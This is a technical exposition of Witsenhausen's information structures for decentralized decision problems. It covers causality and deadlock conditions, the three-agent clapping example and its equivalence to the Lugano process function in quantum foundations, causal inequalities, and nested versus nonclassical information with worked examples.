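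### Why an order gives exactly one outcome

An induction on the number of computed actions shows why CI is enough. Fix a policy profile γ and a state ω.

1. Take any outcome with this state. The first agent in its order can't distinguish it from any other outcome with the same state, so his policy prescribes one particular action in all of them. Every solution of the closed-loop equations must contain that action.
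2. Change the outcome so that he takes this action. The order function may give the new outcome a different order. In this order, find the first agent whose action we haven't computed. We know the actions of everybody before him, and his information depends on nothing else except the state, so his policy again prescribes one particular action.
3. Repeat the second step until we have all N actions. The resulting list satisfies every equation. No other list does, because we never had more than one action to choose from.

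This proves property S, and the order in which we computed the actions is the kind DF requires. The argument works only for a finite number of agents, since otherwise the steps might never end.

SM also requires the solution to vary measurably with the state. CI allows the order to vary very irregularly with the state, so we reach the same solution without using the order. We start from any fixed list of actions and apply all N policies to it at once to get a new list. We then apply the policies to the new list, and continue for N rounds in total. After one round, the action of the agent whom we computed first is correct and stays correct. After two rounds the second agent's is correct too, and after N rounds they all are. Each new list is a measurable function of the state and the previous list, so the final list is a measurable function of the state.

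In the coin example, starting from (0, 0) after heads, the first round gives (1, 0), because agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 copies agent 1's previous 0. The second round gives (1, 1), which is the solution. For two agents who always copy each other, the procedure starting from (0, 1) alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever.

Conversely, DF implies CI. If CI fails, there is an outcome where we can't complete an order. After we have placed some of the agents, perhaps none, every remaining agent has an event in his information field that depends on the actions of the remaining agents. Suppose the agents we have placed always take the actions they take in that outcome, and each remaining agent plays one action if his event occurs and another if it doesn't. Then in any order of all the agents, the first of the remaining agents has an action that depends on his own action or on later ones. This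 profile therefore deadlocks, so the structure doesn't have DF.

### What separates C from CI

Every information field contains the whole space of outcomes as an event. Applied to this event, the definition of C requires that Hₛ itself belong to F. The state and the first k − 1 actions must therefore determine who acts in position k. CI does not require this, because its condition applies to each outcome separately.

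Suppose two agents see nothing, and φ puts agent 1 first when he plays 1 and agent 2 first when agent 1 plays 0. This φ satisfies CI, because any order is acceptable at any outcome when nobody sees anything. It doesn't satisfy C, because anyone running the system would need to know agent 1's action before deciding who moves first. Teneketzis gives a three-agent example of an order function with the same defect.

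Measurability can also fail on its own. If the state is a number between 0 and 1, φ could put agent 1 first whenever the state lies in a set with no well-defined length. The state then determines who goes first, but "agent 1 goes first" isn't an event in B. For agents who see nothing, this φ also satisfies CI and violates C.

Using a constant order fixes both examples. A structure has property C if any suitable order function exists, so finding one φ that fails does not show that the structure lacks C. CI is known to imply C if there are only two agents, if the state and the actions come from countable sets whose single elements are events, or if a constant φ satisfies CI. Whether CI implies C in general was still open when Teneketzis wrote his survey. In finite problems, we can call a structure causal without saying which of the two properties we mean, and Heymann and colleagues use only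 a finite version of C when they prove Kuhn's theorem for causal games.

### What a fixed order can cost

Andersland and Teneketzis show by example that in some control problems, every policy profile whose order is the same in every state is suboptimal. Allowing only these profiles, to avoid the risk of deadlock that comes with a varying order, can therefore be a mistake. Teneketzis counts detection networks among the systems where observing and signalling depend on each other, and a small detection problem shows why a fixed order can do worse.

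Two detectors each report whether a target is present (1) or absent (0), and both possibilities are equally likely. Only one detector has a clear view, and a fair coin, independent of the target, determines which. The detector with the clear view sees whether the target is there. The other sees only that detector's report. The reward is 1 if both reports are right and 0 otherwise.

Under the best policies, a detector with a clear view reports what it sees, and a detector without one copies the other's report. Both reports are then always right, and the expected reward is 1.

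If detector 1 must always go first, its report can't depend on detector 2's. Whenever detector 2 has the clear view, detector 1 has to guess. Suppose it guesses "absent".

| Who has the clear view | Target | Reward if the order varies | Reward if detector 1 always goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | present | 1 | 1 |
| Detector 1 | absent | 1 | 1 |
| Detector 2 | present | 1 | 0 |
| Detector 2 | absent | 1 | 1 |

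The four rows are equally likely, so the fixed order has an expected reward of 3/4. No other policy can improve on this, since any guess that doesn't depend on the target is right half the time. By symmetry, putting detector 2 first also gives 3/4.

The loss depends on how often the order needs to change. If detector 1 has the clear view with probability q, the best profile that puts it first yields q + (1 − q)/2. For q = 0.9 that is 0.95, which a designer may well accept to get a simpler system. A fixed order can never do better than a varying one, because the profiles that keep to it are only some of the profiles available.

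### Finding the best profile when the order varies

Step-by-step optimisation requires knowing which decision comes next. If the order depends on the state and on the policies, it isn't clear where such a method should start. Teneketzis describes a way round this that his co-author Mark Andersland found.

Andersland adds one agent, who acts first, sees the state and announces a prediction of every other agent's action. The original agents then respond to the predicted actions instead of the real ones, so none of them has to wait for another. The reward is the original reward V if every action matches the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Since V is never negative, a wrong prediction never gives a higher reward than a correct one. The order of actions in the new problem can be fixed in advance, with the predictor first and the others in any order.

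In the detection problem, the predictor announces (1, 1) if the target is present and (0, 0) if it is absent. The detector with the clear view reports what it sees and the other copies the predicted report, so both reports match the prediction. The expected reward is 1, as before. In general, if the original structure has property CI and the action sets satisfy a mild measurability condition, a solution within ε of the optimum in the new problem gives policies within ε of the optimum in the original.

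The example of two agents who always copy each other shows why CI matters here. With the earlier utilities of 2 for (0, 0) and 10 for (1, 1), the predictor can announce (1, 1), and both agents will act as predicted. Their profile therefore has a value of 10 in the new problem. But the original equations allow both outcomes, and nobody in the original problem can pick the better one as the predictor does.

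### Which finite games have a tree

The moves along each path of a game tree must have an order, but the order may differ between paths, as CI also allows. Teneketzis therefore concludes that a game with finitely many decisions has an extensive form (a representation as a tree) if and only if its information structure has property CI.

The tree starts with a chance node where nature selects the state. On each branch we place an agent who can act knowing only the state, add a branch for each of his actions, and continue until everybody has acted. In the coin example, the tree first splits into heads and tails. Agent 1 acts first after heads, agent 2 acts first after tails, and the other agent acts second. The tree has eight endpoints, one for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 outcomes.

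Conversely, every path through a tree gives an order for the agents who move along it, and what an agent knows at a node can depend only on how play reached that node. If an agent has no turn on a path, we can add that agent at the end of it with dummy actions, as before.

"Agent" means something different in Kuhn's trees, as *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* explains. Kuhn has one agent for each information set, a group of nodes that the person moving can't tell apart. Witsenhausen's agent has a whole information field. The two agents in the coin example each have three information sets, so Kuhn would count six agents.

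In the version with lamps, agent 1 has only two information sets, "lit" and "dark". The dark set contains one node directly after heads and another after tails and a 0 from agent 2. Agent 2 has already moved at the second node but not at the first. Kuhn's rules permit this, since they only forbid two nodes of the same information set from lying on one path.

If two agents always see each other's action, no tree can represent the problem, because whichever agent we place first after the chance node would have to know which branch the play will take later.

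### Orders that exist only for some policies

CI has to hold for every policy profile, and many real systems don't satisfy it. Teneketzis mentions routing, flow control and concurrency control problems in which only some protocols are free of deadlock. He and Andersland therefore also defined versions of DF, S, SM, C and CI for single profiles. A profile that satisfies the single-profile version of C or CI is free of deadlock and has an expected reward.

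An example from the survey shows why conditions on the information fields can't pick out these profiles. There are three agents, and the state and all actions are 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees the state. Agent 3 plays 1 only if the state and u² are both 1. Agent 2 plays 1 if u¹ and u³ are both 1, or if the state, u¹ and u³ are all 0. Otherwise he plays 0.

Suppose agent 1 plays the opposite of the state. In state 0, agent 1 plays 1, agent 3 plays 0 whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 then plays 0. In state 1, agent 1 plays 0, so agent 2 plays 0 whatever agent 3 does, and agent 3 then plays 0. The agents act in the order 1, 3, 2 in state 0 and 1, 2, 3 in state 1, and each state has one outcome.

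Suppose instead that agent 1 plays the same as the state. In state 0, the equations still have one solution, in which agents 1 and 3 play 0 and agent 2 plays 1. In state 1, agent 1 plays 1 and agents 2 and 3 copy each other, so both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) satisfy the equations.

Agent 1 needs to know only the state to follow either policy. Any information field that lets him play the opposite of the state also lets him match it. So no condition on the information fields alone can admit the profile that works and exclude the other.

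## Unique outcomes without any order of decisions

If the agents can always act in some workable order, every policy profile has exactly one outcome in each state, but the converse is false. Witsenhausen found an example with three agents in which the closed-loop equations always have exactly one solution, although none of the agents can act first. Decades later, physicists studying causality found the same structure in a different way.

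### Three people round a table

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* illustrates Witsenhausen's example with a story. Alice, Bob and Carol sit round a circular table with their eyes closed. Bob sits on Alice's right and Carol on Bob's right. Each extends either the right hand to the right (action 1) or the left hand to the left (action 0). If two hands touch, the third person hears a clap. Nobody learns anything else.

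Let yᵃ be 1 if Alice hears a clap and 0 if she doesn't, and likewise for Bob and Carol. Then

yᵃ = uᵇ(1 − uᶜ)

yᵇ = uᶜ(1 − uᵃ)

yᶜ = uᵃ(1 − uᵇ)

What each person hears depends on the actions of both others.

| Actions (uᵃ, uᵇ, uᶜ) | Whose hands touch | Who hears a clap |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) or (1,1,1) | nobody's | nobody |
| (0,1,0) or (1,1,0) | Bob's and Carol's | Alice |
| (0,0,1) or (0,1,1) | Carol's and Alice's | Bob |
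| (1,0,0) or (1,0,1) | Alice's and Bob's | Carol |

Each person has four policies: always reach left, always reach right, copy (right after a clap, left after silence) and do the opposite (left after a clap, right after silence). That makes 4³ = 64 profiles, and the same argument applies to all of them.

At most one person can hear a clap, because each person extends only one hand and two touching pairs would have to share somebody. The others do what their policies prescribe for silence. So we ask what each person would do in silence:

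- If all three would reach in the same direction, nobody can hear a clap, since that would require the other two to reach towards each other. All three therefore do what they would do in silence, and no hands touch.
- If one of them would reach in a different direction from the other two, exactly one pair of neighbours would reach towards each other. Those two touch hands, and the third person hears the clap and responds as her policy prescribes. Her response doesn't change what the others hear. Silence all round isn't consistent, because this pair would touch, and no other pair would meet.

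Every profile therefore has exactly one outcome. If everybody copies, the outcome is (0,0,0), and if everybody does the opposite, it is (1,1,1). If Alice does the opposite while Bob and Carol copy, then Alice and Bob touch hands, Carol hears the clap, and the outcome is (1,0,1).

Still, nobody can go first if all three respond to what they hear. Each person's information divides the outcomes before anybody has acted, so the structure violates causal implementability (CI), the condition for avoiding deadlock. Teneketzis uses an example of this kind to show that a structure can deadlock even if it is solvable and measurable.

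Expected utility is still well defined. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and only Alice sees it. She does the opposite after heads and copies after tails, while Bob and Carol always copy. The utility is the number of people who reach right. In each state Alice follows one of her four original policies, so the argument above still applies. The outcome is (1,0,1) after heads and (0,0,0) after tails, so the expected utility is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.6. If Carol switches to always reaching right, the outcomes become (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), and the expected utility rises to 2. We can compare the two profiles even though nobody can act before the others in either state under the first profile.

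### Process functions

Researchers in quantum foundations, the study of the basic principles of quantum theory, asked what could happen if they did not assume a global order of events. In their setup, several parties work in closed laboratories. Each party receives one input from the environment, applies an operation of its own choice, and returns one output. The environment determines all the inputs from all the outputs, and loops are possible.

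A process function is a deterministic rule for the environment that allows exactly one consistent history whatever the parties do. In Witsenhausen's terms, a party is an agent, its output is an action, its operation is a policy, and its input is the reading on the agent's instrument. A process function then corresponds to a solvable information structure with a single state of nature.

The best-known example, the Lugano process, has three parties with binary inputs x and outputs a:

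x₁ = a₃(1 − a₂)

x₂ = a₁(1 − a₃)

x₃ = a₂(1 − a₁)

This is Witsenhausen's example under other names. If party 1 is Alice, party 2 is Carol and party 3 is Bob, the first equation becomes yᵃ = uᵇ(1 − uᶜ), the second gives Carol's signal and the third gives Bob's. Witsenhausen published his example in 1971. Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues (2026), in *What makes a causal loop consistent?*, credit the Lugano process to a private communication from Mateus Araújo and Adrien Feix in 2014.

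Baumeler and Wolf (2015) prove the link between consistency and unique solutions in *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points*. They require that the probabilities of all possible histories add up to 1, whatever operations the parties choose. If the environment and the operations are all deterministic, a history has weight 1 if every part of it follows the rules and weight 0 otherwise, so the sum of the weights is the number of consistent histories. This sum is 1 for every choice of operations if and only if the equations always have exactly one solution, or fixed point.

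The two ways of failing to have a unique solution correspond to two paradoxes of time travel. In the grandfather paradox, an effect prevents its own cause, and the equations have no solution. In the bootstrap paradox, an effect is its own cause, as when a traveller hands an author the book that the author will later publish. The equations then have several solutions, and nothing determines which one occurs. *Non-Causal Computation* (Baumeler and Wolf, 2016) contrasts its approach with an earlier model by the physicist David Deutsch, which gives all the solutions equal weight. We could do the same for two agents who copy each other. In Deutsch's model, however, the output depends non-linearly on the input, and in the quantum version quantum states can be cloned.

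### Why a ring of neighbours fails

A simpler loop gives each party its neighbour's output:

x₁ = a₃, x₂ = a₁, x₃ = a₂

If all three parties pass on what they receive, then a₁ = a₂ = a₃, and both (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) are consistent. If one inverts its input while the others pass theirs on, each output would have to differ from itself, so no solution exists.

We can see why the Lugano process avoids this by fixing party 1's policy, working out its output, and looking at what remains for parties 2 and 3.

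| Party 1's policy | Inputs left in the ring | Inputs left in the Lugano process |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | x₂ = 0, x₃ = a₂ | x₂ = 0, x₃ = a₂ |
| Always 1 | x₂ = 1, x₃ = a₂ | x₂ = 1 − a₃, x₃ = 0 |
| Copy | x₂ = a₃, x₃ = a₂ | x₂ = 0, x₃ = a₂ |
| Opposite | x₂ = 1 − a₃, x₃ = a₂ | x₂ = 1 − a₃, x₃ = 0 |

In the ring, if party 1 copies its input or outputs the opposite, parties 2 and 3 each receive information about the other's output, which is the two-agent problem again. In the Lugano process, only one of parties 2 and 3 can influence the other, and party 1's policy determines which. By symmetry, each party controls the direction of influence between the other two.

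The table also shows that testing only constant policies isn't enough. If party 1's output is fixed, the ring becomes a harmless chain. Earlier work had proposed a test that fixes one party's output and checks the process that remains for the others. Dourdent and colleagues show that every valid process passes this test, but so does the ring. They repair the test by also considering operations that keep some of the dependence on the party's output.

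Baumeler and Wolf prove that, in a random environment, consistency requires the average number of consistent histories to be 1 for every choice of operations. Two invalid rings can be combined at random into a process that passes this test. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the environment passes every output on unchanged or inverts every output. If all the parties pass on their inputs, the unchanged ring has two consistent histories and the inverted ring has none, so the average is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

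If the coin counts as part of the state of nature, however, the problem isn't solvable, because each result of the coin leaves some profile without a unique outcome. The histories with the unchanged ring have a total weight of 1, although the coin gives that ring probability ½. The weight would be ½ if the parties ignored their inputs, so their policies would change the probabilities of the coin. The total also depends on those probabilities, and would be 1.2 if they were 0.6 and 0.4.

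### Checking pairs of events

There can be very many policy profiles to check. Dourdent and colleagues (2026) give a criterion that does not involve policies. They define an event as a list of outputs together with a list of inputs. Two events are exclusive if some party receives the same input in both but produces different outputs. A deterministic environment is a process function if and only if its events, one for each list of outputs, are pairwise exclusive.

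In the Lugano process, the outputs (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) both lead to the inputs (0,0,0). Each party has the same input but a different output in the two events, so the events are exclusive. In the ring, the outputs (0,0,0) lead to the inputs (0,0,0), and the outputs (1,1,1) lead to the inputs (1,1,1). No party has the same input in both events, so the events aren't exclusive and the ring fails.

The proof has two directions:

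1. Suppose all the events are pairwise exclusive and two different lists of outputs are consistent with the same policies. Some party then has the same input in both but different outputs. This is impossible, because a policy gives one output for each input. No profile therefore has more than one solution.
2. Suppose two events aren't exclusive. Every party whose outputs differ between them then also receives different inputs. It can follow a policy that gives the first output after the first input and the second output after the second. The remaining parties keep their outputs constant. Both lists of outputs are then consistent with the same policies, so the environment isn't a process function.

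For the first direction, we must still rule out profiles with no solution. Dourdent and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for this, but a counting argument is enough when there are finitely many inputs and outputs. For any list of outputs, one for each party, the environment determines the inputs. If we draw party k's policy at random from all its policies, it gives the required output with probability 1/mₖ, where mₖ is the number of outputs party k can choose from. The list is therefore a solution for a fraction 1/(m₁m₂…mₙ) of all profiles. Since there are m₁m₂…mₙ lists, the average number of solutions per profile is exactly 1. So if no profile has more than one solution, every profile has exactly one.

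For the two agents who see each other's action, the two profiles with two outcomes offset the two with none. By the same count, if the environment in a finite problem allows the bootstrap paradox under some policies, it must allow the grandfather paradox under others, and vice versa.

This can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. If three parties have ten outputs each, and each can distinguish all 100 combinations of the others' outputs, then each has 10¹⁰⁰ policies. But there are only 1,000 lists of outputs, which form 499,500 pairs.

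Dourdent and colleagues also report the number of process functions for parties with binary inputs and outputs, which is 12 for two parties. We can check this by hand. Each party's input can depend on the other's output in four ways, two of which are constant. Of the 16 combinations, the four in which neither input is constant are not process functions. In the other 12, at least one party receives a fixed input and can go first. Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, note that all two-party process functions are compatible with a causal order, however many inputs and outputs there are.

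For three binary parties, there are 16³ = 4,096 environments in which no party's input depends on its own output, and 744 of these are process functions. In 64 of the 744, no party can go first. These 64 are all versions of the Lugano process. Swapping the names 0 and 1 for any of the three outputs and any of the three inputs gives 8 × 8 = 64 different functions, and renaming doesn't change the number of solutions. Renaming an input doesn't change the information field either, so the 64 functions have only eight different information structures in Witsenhausen's terms.

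### A game that beats every order

Baumeler and Wolf describe a game that three parties can win more often with the Lugano process than with any order of decisions. Each party receives a private random bit, s₁, s₂ or s₃. The parties win if party 1 answers s₃(1 − s₂), party 2 answers s₁(1 − s₃) and party 3 answers s₂(1 − s₁). The reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of winning.

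In a causal order, some party must answer before learning anything about the others' bits. If this is party 1, the right answer is 1 in only two of the eight equally likely cases, so its best guess is 0 and the parties win at most 3/4 of the time. This bound holds even if the first party's action influences the order of the other two.

They can reach this bound. Party 1 answers 0 and announces its bit, s₁. If s₁ = 0, party 2 should answer 0 and party 3 should answer s₂, so party 2 sends s₂ to party 3. If s₁ = 1, party 3 should answer 0 and party 2 should answer 1 − s₃, so party 3 sends s₃ to party 2. They lose only if s₃ = 1 and s₂ = 0.

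With the Lugano process, each party sends its own bit as its output and gives its input as its answer. All three answers are always right, so the expected reward is 1. Physicists call a bound like 3/4 a causal inequality. The random mixture of two rings described above also violates a causal inequality, because it lets the parties always win a different game in which no causal order can do better than 5/6.

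### Process matrices

Process matrices are the quantum generalisation of process functions. Ognyan Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner introduced them in 2012. Each party receives a quantum system, applies any operation that quantum theory allows in its laboratory, and returns a quantum system. A matrix W represents the environment. If matrices E and F represent two parties' operations together with the results they obtain, the probability of those results is

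Tr[(E ⊗ F)W]

Here ⊗ combines the two matrices into one, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The environment is consistent if these probabilities are never negative and add up to 1 for every choice of operations. This condition replaces the requirement of a unique solution. Each choice of operations then gives a probability distribution over results, from which we can compute an expected reward. However, W doesn't specify which result occurs in which state of nature.

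With process matrices, two parties are enough to violate a causal inequality. In Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner's game, each party has a random bit, and a third random bit, which only one of them sees, determines who has to guess the other's bit. In any causal order, at least one party has no information about the other's bit when it has to guess, so the probability of winning is at most ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4. With a suitable process matrix, the parties can win with probability (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. According to Baumeler and Wolf, Brukner proved under certain assumptions that no process matrix can do better.

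Two consistent environments can become inconsistent when combined. A channel from the first party to the second is consistent on its own, as is a channel from the second to the first, but together they form a loop with the usual paradoxes. The same is true of classical models, so checking the parts of a model separately doesn't establish that the whole has unique outcomes.

### Problems that are solvable only for some policies

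Physicists who allow time loops have to decide whether to restrict what people can do. Igor Novikov proposed that loops are possible as long as the events along them are consistent, so a time traveller's choices have to fit what has already happened. Process functions instead allow every party to carry out any operation, whatever the others do. A modeller of a sequential decision problem similarly has to choose between restricting the policies and requiring solvability for all of them.

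In the second part of their article on information structures, Andersland and Teneketzis took up the first option. As Teneketzis explains, their conditions for a single profile require an order only for the outcomes the profile produces, and an agent's information matters only as far as his policy uses it.

The people round the table can carry out 56 of the 64 profiles in some order, but not the other 8. If Alice always reaches right, she can go first, because her policy ignores claps. Bob then can't hear a clap, so he goes next, and Carol goes last. If Alice always reaches left, Carol goes second and Bob last. In the remaining 8 profiles, each person either copies or does the opposite. These profiles have unique outcomes and expected utilities, but they deadlock. This can't happen with only two agents who see each other's action, because every profile with a unique outcome then includes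 a constant policy, and the agent who follows it can go first.

Restricting profiles jointly can be inconvenient if the agents choose their policies separately. The linear example lacks a unique outcome only if c₁c₂ = 1, so a designer could require both coefficients to lie strictly between −1 and 1. Their product then can't be 1, and neither agent needs to know the other's coefficient. However, this also rules out harmless pairs such as 2 and 1/4.

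In causal inference, the equations often describe how a system works, and nobody chooses them. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* therefore suggests that requiring a unique solution for all profiles can be too strong if we know something about the actual equations. The paper notes that structural causal models with cycles can arise as equilibrium states of random differential equations. It also builds such a model from Witsenhausen's example:

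X₀ = X₁(1 − X₂) ⊕ N₀ ⊕ X₃

X₁ = X₂(1 − X₀) ⊕ N₁ ⊕ X₄

X₂ = X₀(1 − X₁) ⊕ N₂

X₃ = N₃ and X₄ = N₄

The symbol ⊕ means addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so adding 1 inverts a bit. The disturbances N₀ to N₄ are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.1. In every state, each of X₀, X₁ and X₂ therefore either copies its signal or inverts it. The three variables always follow one of the eight profiles that cannot be carried out in any order, yet their values are unique. Heymann and colleagues find these values by trying all eight combinations of values and keeping the only one that satisfies the equations.

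We can compute probabilities from the unique solution as usual. X₀, X₁ and X₂ are all 0 exactly when N₀ ⊕ N₃, N₁ ⊕ N₄ and N₂ are all 0. Two independent disturbances agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the probability that all three variables are 0 is 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.605. A bet that paid 100 in that case and nothing otherwise would have an expected value of about 60.5.

Heymann and colleagues also check numerically the independence that the information fields reveal in this model. X₃ and X₄ are independent given X₀, X₁ and X₂, but not given only X₀ and X₁. For instance, when X₀ = 0 and X₁ = 1, the probability that X₄ = 1 is 0.1 if X₃ = 0 and 0.474 if X₃ = 1.

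### Can anybody carry it out?

Heymann and colleagues say of the people round the table that "the game cannot start". They regard such games as well-posed but impossible to implement, and welcome Witsenhausen's causality condition because it excludes them. If all three people respond to claps, each has to wait until the other two have acted. They could reach out simultaneously, but the clap would then come too late to influence anybody.

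Letting people repeatedly adjust their actions doesn't reliably find the solution. If a structure has a workable order, applying all N policies N times leads to the solution from any starting point. Here, if everybody copies and we start from (1,0,0), the next rounds give (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) again, so the actions cycle without reaching the solution (0,0,0). Even if the actions did settle down, each person would have acted many times, but the original problem gives each person only one action.

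Baumeler and Wolf draw a different conclusion from the same kind of structure. They think a causal order fixed in advance isn't logically necessary, because loops don't have to lead to contradictions. In *Non-Causal Computation* they suggest that each part of a circuit could have its own clock without any global time. "Earlier" and "later" would then have meaning within each laboratory but not between laboratories. General relativity gives this idea some support, because its equations have solutions with closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that return to their own past.

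The absence of a contradiction doesn't show that anybody can build such a system. Nobody knows whether closed timelike curves exist, and Dourdent and colleagues treat the physical mechanism that would realise all process functions as an open question, mentioning unusual spacetimes and feedback systems as possibilities. Physicists still debate whether quantum experiments have realised indefinite causal order.

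Suppose a black box maps each of d possible values to one of the same d values, and exactly one value maps to itself. An ordinary circuit may need d − 1 queries to find that value. According to Baumeler and Wolf, a working circuit with a consistent loop would need only one, because any other value in the loop would lead to a contradiction. The method requires knowing in advance how many values map to themselves.

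We can simulate process functions by discarding runs. In a classical version, we guess at random what each of the three people will hear, let them act on the guesses, and keep the run only if the guesses turn out to be right. Exactly one of the eight combinations of guesses is right, so we keep one run in eight on average, and the runs we keep always show the unique outcome. Because this rate is the same in every state and for every profile, discarding runs doesn't distort the probabilities of the states, so the average utility of the remaining runs approaches the expected utility. With the ring of neighbours, the rate would be one in four for some profiles and zero for others. If the policies also depended on the state, discarding runs would favour some states over others.

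The three people could instead give their policies to a referee, who solves the closed-loop equations and tells each person which way to reach. This works for all 64 profiles, and each produces the outcome used to calculate its expected utility. But the referee would then act on the information, and the three people would only follow instructions.

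## Nested information: what it adds and what it does not

When the order of decisions is fixed, every profile of measurable policies has a solution map, even if later agents know nothing of what earlier ones knew. Without that knowledge, however, we may be unable to find a best profile by evaluating one decision at a time, and a best profile may not exist.

### Who knows what

Suppose a buyer orders stock for a shop, and a seller then sets the price. Control theorists distinguish four kinds of information structure.

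| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No agent's action affects what another agent observes | The buyer sees a report on demand, and the seller sees only a competitor's price |
| Nested (classical) | Each agent knows everything the earlier agents knew | The seller sees the report and the stock |
| Partially nested (quasi-classical) | Whoever observes an effect of an earlier agent's action also knows what that agent knew | The seller sees the report and the stock, but not the customer survey that a third agent used to write the advertisements |
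| Nonclassical | Some agent observes an effect of an earlier agent's action without knowing what that agent knew | The seller sees the stock but not the report |

Every nested structure is partially nested. Every static structure is too, because the condition for partial nesting applies only where an action affects an observation.

A static problem has no later stage to start from, so we choose all the policies together. *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues) gives an example with two agents and three states, where the aim is to minimize the expected loss. Agent 1 plays U or D and can tell only whether the state is ω₁. Agent 2 plays L or R and can tell only whether the state is ω₃.

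| State | Probability | Loss from (U, L) | (U, R) | (D, L) | (D, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| ω₂ | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ω₃ | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best profile has agent 1 play U in ω₁ and D otherwise, while agent 2 plays L in ω₃ and R otherwise. The losses are 0, 1 and 0, so the expected loss is 0.3. Each loss is the smallest available in its state, so the agents would do no better with full information.

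In a system that runs for many periods, communication delays can determine whether the information is partially nested or nonclassical. Suppose two control stations act every day, and each station's action affects what the other observes the next day. The information is partially nested if they exchange all their observations overnight. If the exchange takes two days, the information is nonclassical, because each station sees the effect of the other's action before it receives the observations that led to that action.

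### Solving a nested problem backwards

In the shop, let the report show strong demand with probability 0.4 and weak demand with probability 0.6. The buyer reads it and orders a large or small stock. The seller sees both the report and the stock, and sets a high or low price.

| Demand | Stock | Utility at a high price | Utility at a low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | large | 10 | 6 |
| strong | small | 7 | 4 |
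| weak | large | 0 | 5 |
| weak | small | 2 | 4 |

We start with the last decision:

1. In each row, the seller picks the better price. The rows are then worth 10, 7, 5 and 4.
2. If demand is strong, the buyer compares 10 for a large stock with 7 for a small one. If it is weak, he compares 5 with 4. He orders a large stock in both cases.
3. The expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

The buyer has 4 policies and the seller has 16, which makes 64 profiles, but we needed only six comparisons. This procedure is dynamic programming. It works because the seller knows what the buyer knew, so the value of a price in each row doesn't depend on the buyer's policy.

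If the report were unreliable, each entry in the table would be a conditional expected utility, which is the utility averaged over the possible true demands given the report and the stock. The buyer's policy still wouldn't affect these entries. In longer problems, the buyer can often replace the full history with a belief state, which is the probability distribution over the present situation given everything observed so far.

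### Hiding the report from the seller

If the seller sees only the stock, the closed-loop equations are u¹ = γ¹(ω) for the buyer and u² = γ²(u¹) for the seller. The seller's action in state ω is therefore γ²(γ¹(ω)). Each agent has 4 policies, and each of the 16 policy profiles has an expected utility.

The backward calculation fails at its first step. To value a high price when the stock is large, we need the probability that demand is strong given a large stock, and that probability depends on the buyer's policy.

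| When the buyer orders a large stock | Probability of strong demand, given a large stock | Value of a high price | Value of a low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| only if demand is strong | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| only if demand is weak | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the buyer never orders a large stock, the conditional probability isn't defined. We therefore can't assign values to the seller's prices before fixing the buyer's policy, but the backward method uses those values to choose the policy.

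We can still compare whole profiles. If the seller responds as well as possible, the expected utility is 5.4 when the buyer always orders a large stock, 6.4 when he does so only if demand is strong, 5.8 when he does so only if it is weak, and 4 when he never does. Under the best policy, he orders a small stock when demand is weak, although a large one would be worth 5 instead of 4 if the seller knew the demand. He gives up 1 unit of utility so that the seller can infer from his order that demand is weak. Mahajan and colleagues call this communication through control actions signalling.

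Signalling can also cause a search that improves one policy at a time to stop before it finds a better profile. Suppose the buyer always orders a large stock and the seller always sets a low price, which gives an expected utility of 5.4. Neither can do better by changing only his own policy, so the search stops there and misses the profile worth 6.4. Control theorists describe a profile that no agent can improve alone as person-by-person optimal.

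### A dynamic program without nesting

In 1973, Witsenhausen found a way to work backwards in any problem with a fixed order of decisions. His "standard form" treats a whole policy as the action at each stage. It replaces an agent's information with the joint probability distribution of the state and the actions so far.

In the shop, each of the buyer's four policies produces one joint distribution of demand and stock. For each distribution, we find the best pricing rule and its expected utility, which gives the values 5.4, 6.4, 5.8 and 4 from above. We go back one stage and choose the buyer's policy that leads to 6.4. Someone who designs both policies in advance can do this calculation without seeing the report or the stock. But the method has to evaluate entire policies at each stage, so it loses most of the computational savings of the nested calculation.

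According to Yüksel, Witsenhausen noted that the steps are well defined if the sets of actions and observations are finite, but did not settle whether they are for infinite sets. The best value at a later stage is a function of the distribution reached so far, found by minimising over a continuum of policies. The minimum of a Borel function over one of its variables may not be Borel, just as the projection of a Borel set may not be, so the method may have to average a function that isn't measurable.

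Yüksel's universal dynamic program replaces the full state ω with the agents' observations and the part of ω that affects the cost. He shows that the value functions are universally measurable, which means that, for any probability measure, each agrees with a Borel function except on a set of probability zero. We can therefore integrate them at every stage. The expected cost of a single profile doesn't depend on this result, because it involves no minimisation.

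### Perfect recall and randomised policies

A player has perfect recall if each of her agents knows everything her earlier agents knew and did. Information is then nested among her own agents, but it need not be nested across the whole game. For example, a poker player remembers her own cards and bets but doesn't see her opponents' cards.

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* defines this without a tree. As in the definition of causality, it uses an order function φ and the sets Hₛ of outcomes whose order begins with the list s, but here φ orders only the player's own agents. Perfect recall requires a φ such that, for every list s = (s₁, …, sₖ) of them,

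E ∩ Hₛ belongs to the information field of sₖ, for every event E about what s₁ to sₖ₋₁ knew and did

Causality limits what an agent may know, whereas perfect recall sets a minimum. But if the model is solvable and a player has perfect recall, her agents also satisfy a version of causality with the same φ.

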